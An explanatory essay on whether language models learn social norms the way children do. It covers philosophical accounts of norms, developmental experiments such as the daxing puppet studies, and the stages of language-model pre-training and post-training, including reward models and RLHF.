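# Whether language models learn social norms the way children do

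## What does it mean to learn a social norm, and how is a language model trained?

Social norms are a group's shared, mostly unwritten rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. They cover serious matters such as theft and broken promises, as well as smaller ones such as how close to stand to someone while talking. Every known society has norms, though their content varies widely, and children pick up the local ones young and largely without lessons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020).

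A large language model is a computer program that produces text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is all right to take a phone call during a film will get the answer no. A child learns such norms by living among people who follow them and object when someone breaks them. Developers fit a language model to an enormous body of writing and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback. Whether the two processes produce the same result depends a good deal on what one means by a norm, and by learning one.

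### Norms, habits, tastes and conventions

A hundred people sit in a dark cinema, and nearly all of them are silent. An observer sees only a regularity in behaviour, and several different things could produce it.

Some of the hundred may stay silent out of personal preference: they like silence when they watch a film, and would want it at home too. Others may do it out of habit, because they never talk in front of a screen and no longer notice. Neither reason depends on other people. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), gives the example of winter coats in Pittsburgh. Everyone there expects everyone else to wear one, but people wear coats because they are cold, not because of that expectation.

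A convention is an arbitrary shared practice that works because others follow it too. The standard analysis is the philosopher David Lewis's, from 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is arbitrary because driving on the left would work as well, and it perpetuates itself because a driver who departs from it alone risks a crash. Sweden switched smoothly from left to right on 3 September 1967 because, according to Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), nobody wanted to keep left once everybody expected others to keep right. Which side of the stairs people use when leaving a cinema is also a convention of this sort.

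Keeping quiet is different, because an audience that talked throughout would not have found an equally good way to watch a film. People are also tempted to cheat, since a person with something to say to her neighbour does best if she says it while everyone else stays silent. The audience stays quiet because of a social norm, a shared rule upheld by the expectations and reactions of others. A reaction that rewards or punishes conduct is called a sanction, and sanctions range from a frown to imprisonment. Those that support social norms are informal. They include punishments such as gossip, open criticism and exclusion, and rewards such as liking and trust. In the cinema a turned head is usually enough, but reactions can be rougher at the ticket counter. The psychologist Stanley Milgram sent his students to push into queues there, and Bicchieri reports that in more than half the cases people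 reacted very negatively, with anything from dirty looks to shoves.

The line between conventions and norms is less clear than these cases suggest. Margaret Gilbert argued against Lewis that conventions are themselves normative. If there is a convention of sending thank-you notes, one ought to send them, even if few people still do. Lewis had anticipated such objections in 1969, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because people come to expect conformity and reproach those who fail to conform. Gilbert answered that a tendency is not enough, since rational people could in theory maintain a convention in Lewis's sense without ever treating it as a norm. The content of a rule also does not determine what kind of rule it is. Fairness can be a social norm for one person and a moral norm for another. People tend to treat moral norms as binding regardless of what an authority or local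 custom says.

### Bicchieri's account

For Bicchieri, a rule such as staying silent in the cinema is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type, and if they prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may be ready to enforce it with sanctions.

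A film-goer keeps quiet because she believes that audiences here keep quiet and that the people around her think she should. At a sing-along screening the same woman will sing, because her preference for keeping quiet was conditional on those beliefs. A rough way to tell a norm from a habit is to ask people what they would do if most of the others stopped. The others who count are the person's reference network, meaning those whose conduct and approval matter to her in that choice, whether or not they are in the room.

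A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, and it can differ from a person's own view. Everyone in the audience might be content with a little whispering during the advertisements, while each person takes the silence as proof that the others would mind. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain a norm that hardly anyone likes. Bicchieri suspects that it helps sustain female genital cutting in Sudan. In a 2006 survey of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49, the prevalence of the practice was 89.3 per cent and support for it was 23.7 per cent. The survey asked about attitudes but not expectations, so it could not show whether the women misjudged one another's views or knew them and felt forced to comply.

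The account has a mathematical side as well. Suppose two neighbours can each keep quiet or chat. With no norm in play, each ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

- I chat and you keep quiet
- we both keep quiet
- we both chat
- I keep quiet and you chat

This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. Chatting is better for me whatever you do, and the same goes for you, so we both chat and land on the third-best outcome. For someone who follows the norm, and whose two expectations are met, the ranking changes to:

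- we both keep quiet
- we both chat
- I chat and you keep quiet
- I keep quiet and you chat

Each person now does best by matching the others, staying quiet if they are quiet and talking if they talk. The norm has turned a conflict of interest into a problem of coordination, so each person's choice depends on what she expects the others to do. A norm-follower has to estimate how likely her neighbours are to follow the norm too, and hearing two people talk in the next row will lower her estimate. Bicchieri sees the same pattern in laboratory games of this kind, where cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

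She offers the conditions as a "rational reconstruction", precise enough to yield predictions, rather than as a description of conscious reasoning. She holds that much norm-following is automatic. When the lights go down, people recognise the setting, apply a stored rule and stop talking. They notice the beliefs behind the rule only when something contradicts those beliefs. Her definition also allows a norm to exist without anyone visibly obeying it. She cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could put them under an obligation by offering help. Their secrecy makes sense only if they had a norm of reciprocity.

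### Knowing, following and holding a norm

Learning a social norm can mean coming to know it, follow it, or hold it. A person *knows* a norm if she can state it, or predict what people will do and what they will object to. She *follows* it if her behavior fits it. She *holds* it if it motivates her and she is prepared to enforce it. Holding a norm involves a normative attitude, which means regarding acts as correct or incorrect and keeping oneself and others to that standard.

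A person can know a norm without following it, and can follow it without holding it. A tourist who has read a guidebook knows the rule about silence in cinemas before ever entering one. A man who answers his phone during the film, whispering an apology, knows the rule and is breaking it. A teenager who is silent only while the usher stands in the aisle is following the rule for the moment. A woman who glares at the man with the phone, and who would feel uneasy about taking a call herself, holds the norm.

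Psychological models of norms divide along similar lines. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an influential model in 2007, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In their model, one mechanism detects signs that a norm exists and infers what it requires. Another stores the norm, detects when it applies, and generates motivation both to comply and to punish those who do not. Sripada and Stich consider this motivation intrinsic, meaning that people who have internalized a norm want to comply for its own sake. Other motives can still outweigh it, as when a diner feels he ought to leave a tip but keeps the money. Other theorists treat the motivation as instrumental. In their view, people comply to avoid trouble or meet expectations, and would have no motivation to comply if there were no trouble to avoid or expectations to meet.

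Bicchieri's conditional preferences belong with the second family, but she allows for motives other than fear. Some people comply to escape punishment, some to please, and others because they find the expectations of those around them legitimate and accept that a reprimand would be legitimate too. Someone in this last group would stay quiet in a cinema without an usher to enforce the norm. That is enough to count as holding the norm, even if the same person would talk in a cinema where everybody else did.

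Language models may learn to know, follow and hold norms in different ways, so the comparison with children may have a different answer for each, and the evidence differs too. A questionnaire can show that someone knows a norm, but, at least in people, it is a poor guide to whether they follow or hold it. Bicchieri notes that in a long line of studies, people's general attitudes correlate only weakly with their behaviour. To find out whether someone follows a norm, researchers have to watch what she does, and to find out whether she holds it, they have to watch what she does when nobody can punish her or when someone else breaks the norm.

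### Pre-training: predicting the next piece of text

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of writing. The model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

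Since the text already exists, the right answer is always at hand, and nobody has to label anything. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and computes a loss, a measure of how badly the model did:

loss = −log p(next token given the preceding text)

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. The lower the probability, the higher the loss. Take the words "The usher asked them to keep", which in the source text run on with "quiet". With natural logarithms, the loss before and after some training might be:

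p("quiet") = 0.05, loss = −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00  
p("quiet") = 0.50, loss = −log 0.50 ≈ 0.69

After computing the loss, the program works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this with more text an enormous number of times. Because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence, the lasting improvements come from patterns that recur across many texts. To write, the finished model picks a token according to the probabilities it predicts, adds it to the text and predicts again.

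A language model is exposed to norms through what people have written. Film scripts, reviews, novels and online complaints contain descriptions of what audiences do, statements of what they ought to do, and accounts of what happened when someone used a phone. These texts therefore contain evidence of both expectations in Bicchieri's account. Other people take part in pre-training only as authors, who were writing for one another. No one responds to the model's predictions, and a bad prediction only produces a higher loss and a small change to the parameters.

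### Post-training: examples, ratings, principles and tasks

A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, which may not answer a question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early model that might continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though the question came from an exam paper. Later stages, called post-training, use examples, ratings, written principles or rewards to change how the model behaves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, gives the usual order as demonstrations, then preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks.

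Demonstrations are example dialogues that pair a request with a good reply. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that training on them uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, applied to better-chosen text. People or a stronger model write the examples. The examples are fixed before training begins, and whoever wrote them does not react to anything the model produces.

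When a model is trained on preferences, its own replies start to affect the training. Suppose a user asks whether he may take a call in the cinema if he keeps his voice down. The model produces two replies, one telling him to step outside and the other telling him to go ahead, and a human rater picks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a change in the training target, from a curated answer in the earlier stage to a ranking of candidate replies.

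Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score r. A standard formula links scores to choices:

p(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the rater chooses A. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices raters made. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. A penalty commonly keeps the model from drifting too far from the version that began the stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant that needs less computation, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model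 directly from the raters' comparisons, without a reward model.

People influence this stage, but their influence may be indirect. Raters usually follow the developer's instructions, and CSET notes that reasonable raters can disagree, partly along demographic lines. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for post-training, no one rated the model's replies during reinforcement learning from feedback. The developers used an existing reward model to generate every reward.

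Using written principles further reduces people's direct role in judging replies. In Constitutional AI, a method the company Anthropic had made public by 2022, a model criticises its own replies to provocative requests and revises them to be less harmful, and the developers train it on the revised versions. A language model then follows instructions written by people to rank further replies in place of human raters.

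The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks, needs no judge when a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. These checks work well for mathematics and programming, but as Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) observe in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, they do not extend to open-ended requests. For such requests, including those for advice on how to behave in a cinema, developers still depend on somebody's preferences or on a model of those preferences.

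## How do children learn norms by taking part in social life?

Around age three, children begin to enforce norms on other people. They object when someone plays a game the wrong way or tears up another person's drawing, even though they aren't affected themselves, and they often phrase the objection as a general rule ("one doesn't do it like that"). A child who does this seems to accept the norm as well as know it. Psychologists have since asked what comes before this behaviour, how little a child has to see before she infers a norm, and whether her objections really show that she accepts it.

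### Before the first norms

Babies respond to other people's distress from birth. In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2026) describes a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at recordings of a five-month-old's cry, a computer-generated cry or white noise. The sound may simply have upset the newborns, but six-month-olds seldom became upset when a baby near them started to cry. They tended to lean towards the other baby, gesture or touch it, and look concerned.

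This sensitivity may help children acquire norms against harm later on, but other animals share it. In a 1964 study, most of the rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than pull a chain that brought them food but gave a neighbouring monkey an electric shock. Evidence that other primates enforce rules as bystanders is much weaker. The review *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) cites an experiment in which chimpanzees punished those that stole food from them but not those that stole food from another chimpanzee.

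Infants also form expectations about how people behave. Around their first birthday, they expect different people to use the same word for an object, but they don't expect people to share the same tastes. From about 15 months, they expect someone handing things out to two people to give them equal shares. Researchers infer much of this from how long infants look at an event, since infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that researchers cannot tell from looking times whether infants have expectations about what people will do or about what they ought to do.

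A famous finding that infants prefer helpful characters is now in doubt. In 2007 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who had helped another climb a hill over one who had pushed the climber back down. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment across 37 laboratories and found that 49 per cent of the infants chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

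Joint attention, in which an infant and an adult attend to the same thing and share the experience, appears at 9 to 12 months. In their second year, children begin to pursue joint goals, for example in pretend play. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) tested whether toddlers already expect a partner to do things the way "we" do them. In one experiment, with 60 infants, an adult brought out two boxes and pairs of objects, such as a toy pig and a toy horse. She told half the infants that each object had to go in a particular box. The other half heard that either object could go in either box, and watched her choose. The two groups copied her placements equally often when their turn came.

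A puppet then put the animals in the opposite boxes. Most infants let most of these mistakes pass, but those who had heard "must" corrected the puppet in 26 per cent of trials, for instance by moving an animal or pointing out the right box to the puppet, compared with 10 per cent for those who had heard "can". In an earlier experiment with 60 other infants, the rates were 22 per cent for an established game and 8 per cent for something the adult seemed to be making up. The two groups in the box experiment had copied the adult equally, so simply liking her arrangement does not explain the difference. Schmidt and colleagues interpret the corrections as reflecting a norm between "you" and "me" that the child has not yet extended to people in general.

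### The puppet that plays the game wrong

Much of the later work copies an experiment in *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008). The experiment used newly invented games so that no child could know the rules beforehand. In one, called daxing, an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. The child had a turn, and then a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax and tipped the board.

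In the control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good things to do and did not name a game. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tipped the board exactly as before. A child who simply preferred the bat would have had as much reason to object here as in the game condition.

The study showed 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds two tasks of each kind. The researchers distinguished normative protest, such as "It does not go like this!", from imperative protest, such as "Take the stick!", which might express only the child's own wishes. Three-year-olds produced significantly more normative protest when tipping was a mistake. Two-year-olds did not, but they did protest more at the mistake when the researchers also counted imperative protest.

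A second study tested whether children understand that the rules of a game bind only those who are playing it. This time every child learned the game. Max then said either that he would dax too, or that he would not dax and would do something else, such as build with the blocks. In both cases he did the other activity. Twenty-four new three-year-olds protested much more when he had said he would dax. So did twenty-four two-year-olds playing simpler games, though almost none of them used normative language.

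Children protest outside games as well. In a study from 2011, a puppet said she did not like an absent puppet's drawing and tore it up. Significantly more three-year-olds protested than when she tore up a blank sheet. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children of this age also object to theft and defend a person's right to use her own property when someone tries to stop her.

### What protest cannot show

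*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) gives three other possible explanations for the daxing result. The child may object because Max disobeyed the adult, who had just laid down how the game is played. She may think Max can't manage the bat and want to help him. Or she may be reacting to the fact that he says he will dax and then does something else. None of these explanations applies in the control condition, where Max doesn't disobey anyone or fail at anything, and does what he said he would.

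To see how much a mismatch between words and actions matters, Brandl and colleagues acted out stories with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. In one story, a figure announced that she was going to cross the road and crossed at a red light. In another, she made the same announcement at a green light but walked across the yard instead. Nearly all the children answered questions about the traffic-light rules correctly. Yet only five (14 per cent) said anything when the figure crossed at red, and only one of those used normative words, while 15 (41 per cent) commented when she walked across the yard. The use of toys does not explain the children's silence, because 15 of 32 children protested in normative language when the researchers acted out daxing with miniature figures.

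These numbers weaken the daxing study as evidence, but the three explanations do not apply to every study. Brandl and colleagues themselves classify the study of the torn drawing and another on property rights as free of all three problems. The puppet that the 18-month-olds corrected had not said which box it would use, so its words and actions could not conflict. However, an adult had told those infants where the animals must go, so they may have corrected the puppet out of obedience to her.

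Brandl and colleagues also ask what a protest would have to express to count as normative. On Bicchieri's definition, people who follow a social norm believe that others expect them to comply. A three-year-old who calls out "That's wrong!" may know the rule and be annoyed at the surprise without any beliefs about what people expect of one another. Brandl and colleagues accept that the definition may be too strict for young children, who might grasp that others should follow a rule before they can think about other people's beliefs. They conclude that protest supports, but does not settle, the claim that children understand norms.

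Silence is also hard to interpret, because some of the children who kept quiet about daxing may have noticed the error but been too shy to mention it. Rakoczy and colleagues had Max make practical mistakes in warm-up tasks, such as forgetting a tool he needed, and the children who stepped in during those tasks protested more later.

Much of the evidence that three-year-olds enforce norms comes from experiments with games. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms at all, so we can learn little from these experiments about how social norms develop. On this view, children first learn norms as a practical skill, through emotional engagement and negotiation with other people from the first year onwards. Rakoczy and colleagues had themselves noted that games may be a special case, because a game can be self-contained while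 something like property depends on many other ideas.

### Inferring a norm from one action

An adult who says "this is how daxing goes" has more or less told the child that there is a rule. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested children without such hints. In the first experiment, with 48 three-year-olds, a woman rummaged in her bag, pulled out an object and something to use as a tool, laughed, and did something pointless with them, such as pushing the object forward with the end of a piece of wood. She didn't name a game or tell anyone how to do it.

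She demonstrated this to a third of the children, making eye contact with them. Another third watched a stranger at the next table do it on purpose, and the rest saw the stranger seem to do it by accident, saying "Oops!" A puppet then moved the same object in a different way. In a second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, including a damaged snail shell and a piece of bark.

The children inferred a norm from the single deliberate action and protested when the puppet broke it. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy's summary of the work with the rubbish bag, an action had this effect unless it looked accidental. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", meaning that they find norms where there are none.

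*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* reports an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds protested more when the adult had seemed to know what the objects were for than when she had seemed to be inventing a use for them. In the 2016 experiments, the adult always seemed to be inventing the use, and the children still inferred a norm. It seems that the adult's apparent familiarity with the objects strengthens the inference but isn't necessary for it.

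Children who learn norms by watching what others do will make mistakes. When they hear that most members of an imaginary group called Hibbles wear red, they conclude that a new Hibble *should* wear red. Children also copy steps in a task that clearly have no effect, and object when someone else leaves them out. They drop these steps when the aim is to be efficient, which suggests that they see them as a convention rather than as necessary for the result. Copying without knowing the reason is still useful to someone new to a culture, because many customs have no visible purpose and a learner who waited for a reason would miss them.

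### Children who make their own rules

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched children play marbles in the early 1930s and questioned them about the rules. He concluded that young children regard rules as sacred and unchangeable, handed down by authorities, and that they accept that players can change a rule by agreement only from about age ten. But the rules he asked about had come from adults or older children, so his younger subjects may have doubted only their own right to change them.

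Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014), in *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, left children alone with a task that had no rules yet. Fifty-four five-year-olds worked in groups of three on a marble run about four metres long. One child had to release the marbles, another had to bridge a hole in the tube with a hand, and a third had to divert the marbles into a bucket. The stations were too far apart for one child to work them all. An adult explained that marbles in the bucket would win rewards, pretended not to know how the run worked, and left the room.

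Each group played seven rounds on each of two days. On the third day, the researchers split up the groups and put each experienced child with two newcomers. Throughout, they coded what the children said, distinguishing commands ("Put the marble in there") from normative statements ("You must put the marble in here"). They also distinguished statements about the present moment from generic ones ("Marbles always go here").

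The children created norms about how one should play without any adult prompting. When they taught the newcomers, their language became more generic and objective. They also did not renegotiate how to coordinate, and they presented rules they had made up two days earlier as facts about the game. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that young children learn norms only from adults, although these children were five, two years older than most of the children who corrected Max.

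Three-year-olds already have some idea of where rules come from. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, children of this age enforced a new game rule if everyone involved had agreed to it, but not if anyone had dissented, even when 90 per cent had agreed. An article from the foundation-backed science site BOLD, *Young children don't blindly adopt adult norms*, describes a study in which four- to seven-year-olds watched videos of children playing a sorting game. If one child or an adult had set the rules, the viewers thought only that person could change them. If the group had agreed on the rules, younger viewers thought any player could change them, and older viewers thought nobody could.

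### Hitting and school uniforms

Children also treat some rules as beyond anyone's power to change. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed an interview to find out which. An interviewer presents two school rules, for example that pupils must wear a uniform and that they must not hit each other. Children usually agree that both apply. The interviewer then asks questions such as these:

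- Suppose the teacher says that nobody has to follow the rule. Is it all right to break it then?
- Does the rule hold for children in another country?

Preschool children typically say that a teacher may abolish uniforms but that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Turiel found this pattern in children as young as three and four, who also judged moral breaches to be more serious than breaches of convention and less dependent on a rule. In his view, children arrive at the distinction by thinking about how actions affect people. Hitting hurts someone regardless of what the teacher has said, but not wearing a uniform matters only because a rule requires it.

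An interview shows what a child says about an imaginary case, and it does not work with children who cannot yet follow the questions. Protest experiments, which test whether children object when someone breaks a rule, give some independent support for interview findings. In a 2012 study, three-year-olds objected to moral violations equally whether the offender belonged to their own group or another, but they enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group.

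Researchers dispute how far the distinction extends beyond examples such as hitting and uniforms. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias asked adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. University students tended to treat these acts as matters of convention or personal choice. Many other participants, especially poorer ones, condemned them as wrong everywhere, the response Turiel's account predicts for harmful acts.

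Other researchers found harmful acts that people treat as conventional. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues asked adults about harms outside the playground, such as a ship's officer whipping a sailor. Many said that whipping was acceptable three centuries ago, when it was legal and customary, but is unacceptable now. Defenders of the moral/conventional distinction reply that these people may believe the circumstances of the time justified flogging, for instance to keep order at sea, rather than that custom alone made it right.

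These studies do not refute the preschool finding, since they tested older children and adults on different acts. They challenge the larger claim that everyone sorts norms into the same two kinds according to harm. A safer conclusion is that young children treat prohibitions on familiar harms as independent of authority, and that which other prohibitions a person comes to treat this way depends partly on where and how she grows up.

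### Following a norm at a cost

A child gives up little by correcting a puppet, but Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, gave children a reason not to comply. They invited 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. Each child first said which snack, cup, plate and tea she felt like using, then heard someone on what she took to be a live video call endorse one of the less appealing options, such as a vegetable rather than a doughnut. Half of the endorsements stated a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") and half stated a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack").

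Each child had two chances to give up their own choice for a norm and two to give it up for a preference. On average, children did so 0.56 times for norms and 0.37 times for preferences. The difference was statistically significant and appeared whether the speaker was an adult or a six-year-old girl, so obedience to adults is an unlikely explanation. However, an adult host repeated every endorsement, and a three-year-old may see a six-year-old as an authority. The norm and preference sentences also differed in several ways ("we" versus "I", "always" versus "today", a named group versus none), and Li and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these influenced the children.

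Children followed the norm in 28 per cent of trials, so they usually stuck with what they wanted. When a puppet later ignored the endorsements, they protested only 6 per cent of the time. A single mild sentence about what "we always" do evidently influences children much less than the rules of a game they have just learned and played.

The gap between judgement and conduct is wider for fair sharing. Smith, Blake and Harris, in *I Should but I Won't* (2013), asked children aged three to eight how they should divide stickers with another child, and then let them do it. At every age, children said that they and others should share equally. They also predicted that other children had shared equally with them. Yet only the seven- and eight-year-olds gave away half, while the younger children kept more for themselves.

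In a second study, the researchers asked three- to six-year-olds what they would do, and the children correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. This counts against the idea that the younger children meant to be fair but gave in to temptation. Scores on a test of self-control did not explain the change with age either. Smith and colleagues suggest that children know the norm by three, and that over the following years they give it more weight when following it means giving something up.

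A four-year-old can know the norm of equal sharing and demand that others follow it without following it herself. Protesting when others break a norm is therefore not enough to show that a child follows it, and a child who divides stickers selfishly may still have a norm of fairness.

### Children in other societies

Most of the children in these experiments lived in Germany or the United States, and Li and colleagues describe their own sample as relatively affluent. Tunçgenç and colleagues used the daxing procedure with Turkish two- and three-year-olds and also found protest, according to a summary by Brandl and colleagues. The study also included a puppet whose hands were tied, which tried to use the tool, failed twice and then tipped the board. The children offered this puppet more help, but they protested against it in normative language no less than against a puppet that had chosen to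 tip the board. They did not yet seem to excuse someone who could not comply, at least in a game. In moral cases, according to Schmidt and Rakoczy, young children do hold back from protesting when the offender had no choice.

The broadest comparison is *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022), by Kanngiesser and colleagues. They tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight small- and large-scale societies. Children learned one rule for sorting objects and then watched another child sort them. In all eight societies, the observers intervened more often when the other child had, unknown to them, learned a different rule than when both had learned the same one. How often they intervened varied a good deal between societies, as did the form, which ranged from spoken protest to gestures and taking over the objects. These interventions predicted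 whether the other child adopted the observer's rule.

Children outside Western countries therefore enforce norms too. The study does not show that enforcement starts at the same age everywhere, because its youngest participants were five. There is still little evidence on two- and three-year-olds outside the West.

### Shared intentionality and its critics

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who co-authored many of these experiments, explains this behaviour by arguing that norms grow out of shared intentionality, the ability and motivation to share goals, attention and commitments with others as a "we". In *Becoming Human* (2019), he argues that shared intentionality develops in two steps.

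The first step comes at 9 to 12 months, when infants begin to attend to things jointly with another person. As they do things together, the partners come to share a standard. Two people carrying a table each have a part to play, and one who lets go has failed at something they were both committed to. The toddler who corrects a puppet about the pig's box would be applying this kind of standard. The second step comes at about three, when the "we" expands from two partners to the cultural group. The child now thinks a rule applies to anyone who joins in, puts the group's way ahead of her own wishes, and protests when others depart from it. *Young children enforce social norms* similarly attributes enforcement to a growing identification with the group and a wish to preserve its ways.

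Tomasello treats these abilities as maturational, meaning that they emerge at a certain age, but only if the child has had the right kind of social life. No amount of practice will produce joint attention in a six-month-old, for example, and the ability does not develop normally without social experience.

Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, accept the general idea but dispute the timetable. Tomasello holds that children do not relate to others as full partners, with mutual respect and accountability, until about age three. Moll and colleagues reply that babies of two or three months already smile and coo at people, expect a response, and become upset when an adult's face goes blank. Babies this young cannot apologise or demand an apology, but Moll and colleagues think they already address another person as "you".

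Their objection to the second step matters more for norms. They doubt that three-year-olds think of rules as belonging to a group. A girl whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato learns the right way to prepare potatoes. She need not think of it as *our* way, and may not know that other people do it differently. On this account, a three-year-old corrects others because she believes there is a correct way to do the thing and that someone has shown it to her.

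Moll and colleagues also question whether three-year-olds grasp rivalry between groups, which is part of Tomasello's evolutionary account. In an experiment where children raced an opponent to fill a stick with beads, those under four or five did not see that they could win by taking beads from the pile their opponent needed. Moll and colleagues also think Tomasello plays down the change at four to five, when children come to understand that people can act on false beliefs. Tomasello suggests that three-year-olds do badly on the standard tests of this understanding because they have just discovered an objective view of things and apply it too widely. But two-year-olds fail the same tests, so there is no drop in performance at three for that discovery to explain.

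The experiments do not settle whether children understand a norm as "our way" or "the right way". Three-year-olds enforce game rules only on members of their own group, which supports Tomasello's view. Moll and colleagues would reply that groups in an experiment have clear labels, which the groups in a child's life often lack. The tea party does not help much, because the words "at Duke" and "always" came together. The children's response to the stranger with the rubbish bag seems to fit Moll and colleagues' reading better, because they took her action as a rule even though nothing marked her as a member of their group.

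Some other theories start from feelings such as resentment and sympathy, while some posit an inborn mechanism for acquiring norms. At the opposite extreme, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes early norm learning to the same general statistical learning that children use for everything else. Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that most of these accounts are too vague to yield competing predictions, and they want proponents to agree in advance on a test that would decide between them.

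## How much of human norm learning is itself statistical?

Family life gives children data to learn from, so the contrast between children interacting with people and language models computing statistics over text is less sharp than it sounds. A child gets a few corrections, some remarks, and a great deal of behaviour to watch, and has to work out which rule the adults are following and how far it extends. Several researchers now describe that step with formulas from probability theory and linguistics. These formulas make definite predictions, whereas Schmidt and Rakoczy found that most theories of norm learning do not.

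### The size principle

Suppose a boy throws things around the kitchen and his father sometimes says "Don't!" The father might have a narrow rule against throwing hard objects, which covers four kinds of act: throwing a cup, a spoon, a block or a toy car. Or he might have a wide rule against throwing anything, which covers those four and eight more, such as throwing a cushion or a sock. So far he has objected to the boy throwing a cup, a block and a spoon, which fits both rules.

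The two rules do not fit equally well. If the objections are a random sample of the acts the rule forbids, the probability of seeing these examples under a rule h is:

P(data given h) = (1/|h|)^n

Here |h| is the number of kinds of act the rule covers and n is the number of examples. For the two rules this gives:

narrow rule: (1/4)^3 = 1/64  
wide rule: (1/12)^3 = 1/1,728

The examples favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1, because under the wide rule it would be quite a coincidence that all three objections concerned hard objects. According to the size principle, each new example adds the most support to the smallest rule that fits all the examples. A fourth objection to a hard object would raise the odds to 81 to 1.

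The boy's conclusion should also depend on his prior, meaning how plausible he found each rule beforehand. He should now be about 96 per cent confident in the narrow rule if he first thought the two equally likely, but only 75 per cent confident if he thought the wide rule nine times as likely. The sampling assumption matters too. If he only ever throws hard objects, his father never has a chance to object to a thrown cushion, so the boy can't learn anything about cushions from the three objections.

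Pre-training pushes a language model in the same direction. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over all twelve acts would have a loss of ln 12 ≈ 2.48 on each example, while one that spread it evenly over only the four acts would have a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Over three examples, the difference is ln 27 ≈ 3.30.

### Acts, omissions and outsiders

Most people think they should not break their promises, but few think they must stop everyone else from breaking theirs. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols argues that children can learn such distinctions through general-purpose statistical reasoning. A person's own broken promises are a small part of all broken promises, so a child who hears only about her own has reason to infer that the rule covers only those. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains that Nichols treats side effects the same way. The outcomes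 people intend, such as making a classmate cry to create a diversion, are a subset of the outcomes they foresee, which also include side effects, such as making her cry by setting off the fire alarm.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), tested the idea by showing people example violations of unfamiliar rules. After just one example of someone deliberately causing an outcome, people inferred that the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it. They counted a failure to prevent the outcome as a violation only if the examples had included such failures.

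*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog essay about this work, agrees that this is a sensible way to learn an arbitrary rule but argues that moral rules should not be arbitrary. Someone who asks what a rule is for may find cases it should cover but doesn't. A law that lets men but not women own property is easy to learn from examples, but it is hard to think of a purpose that would justify it. The size principle can explain how someone learns such a law, but not how they come to think it unjust.

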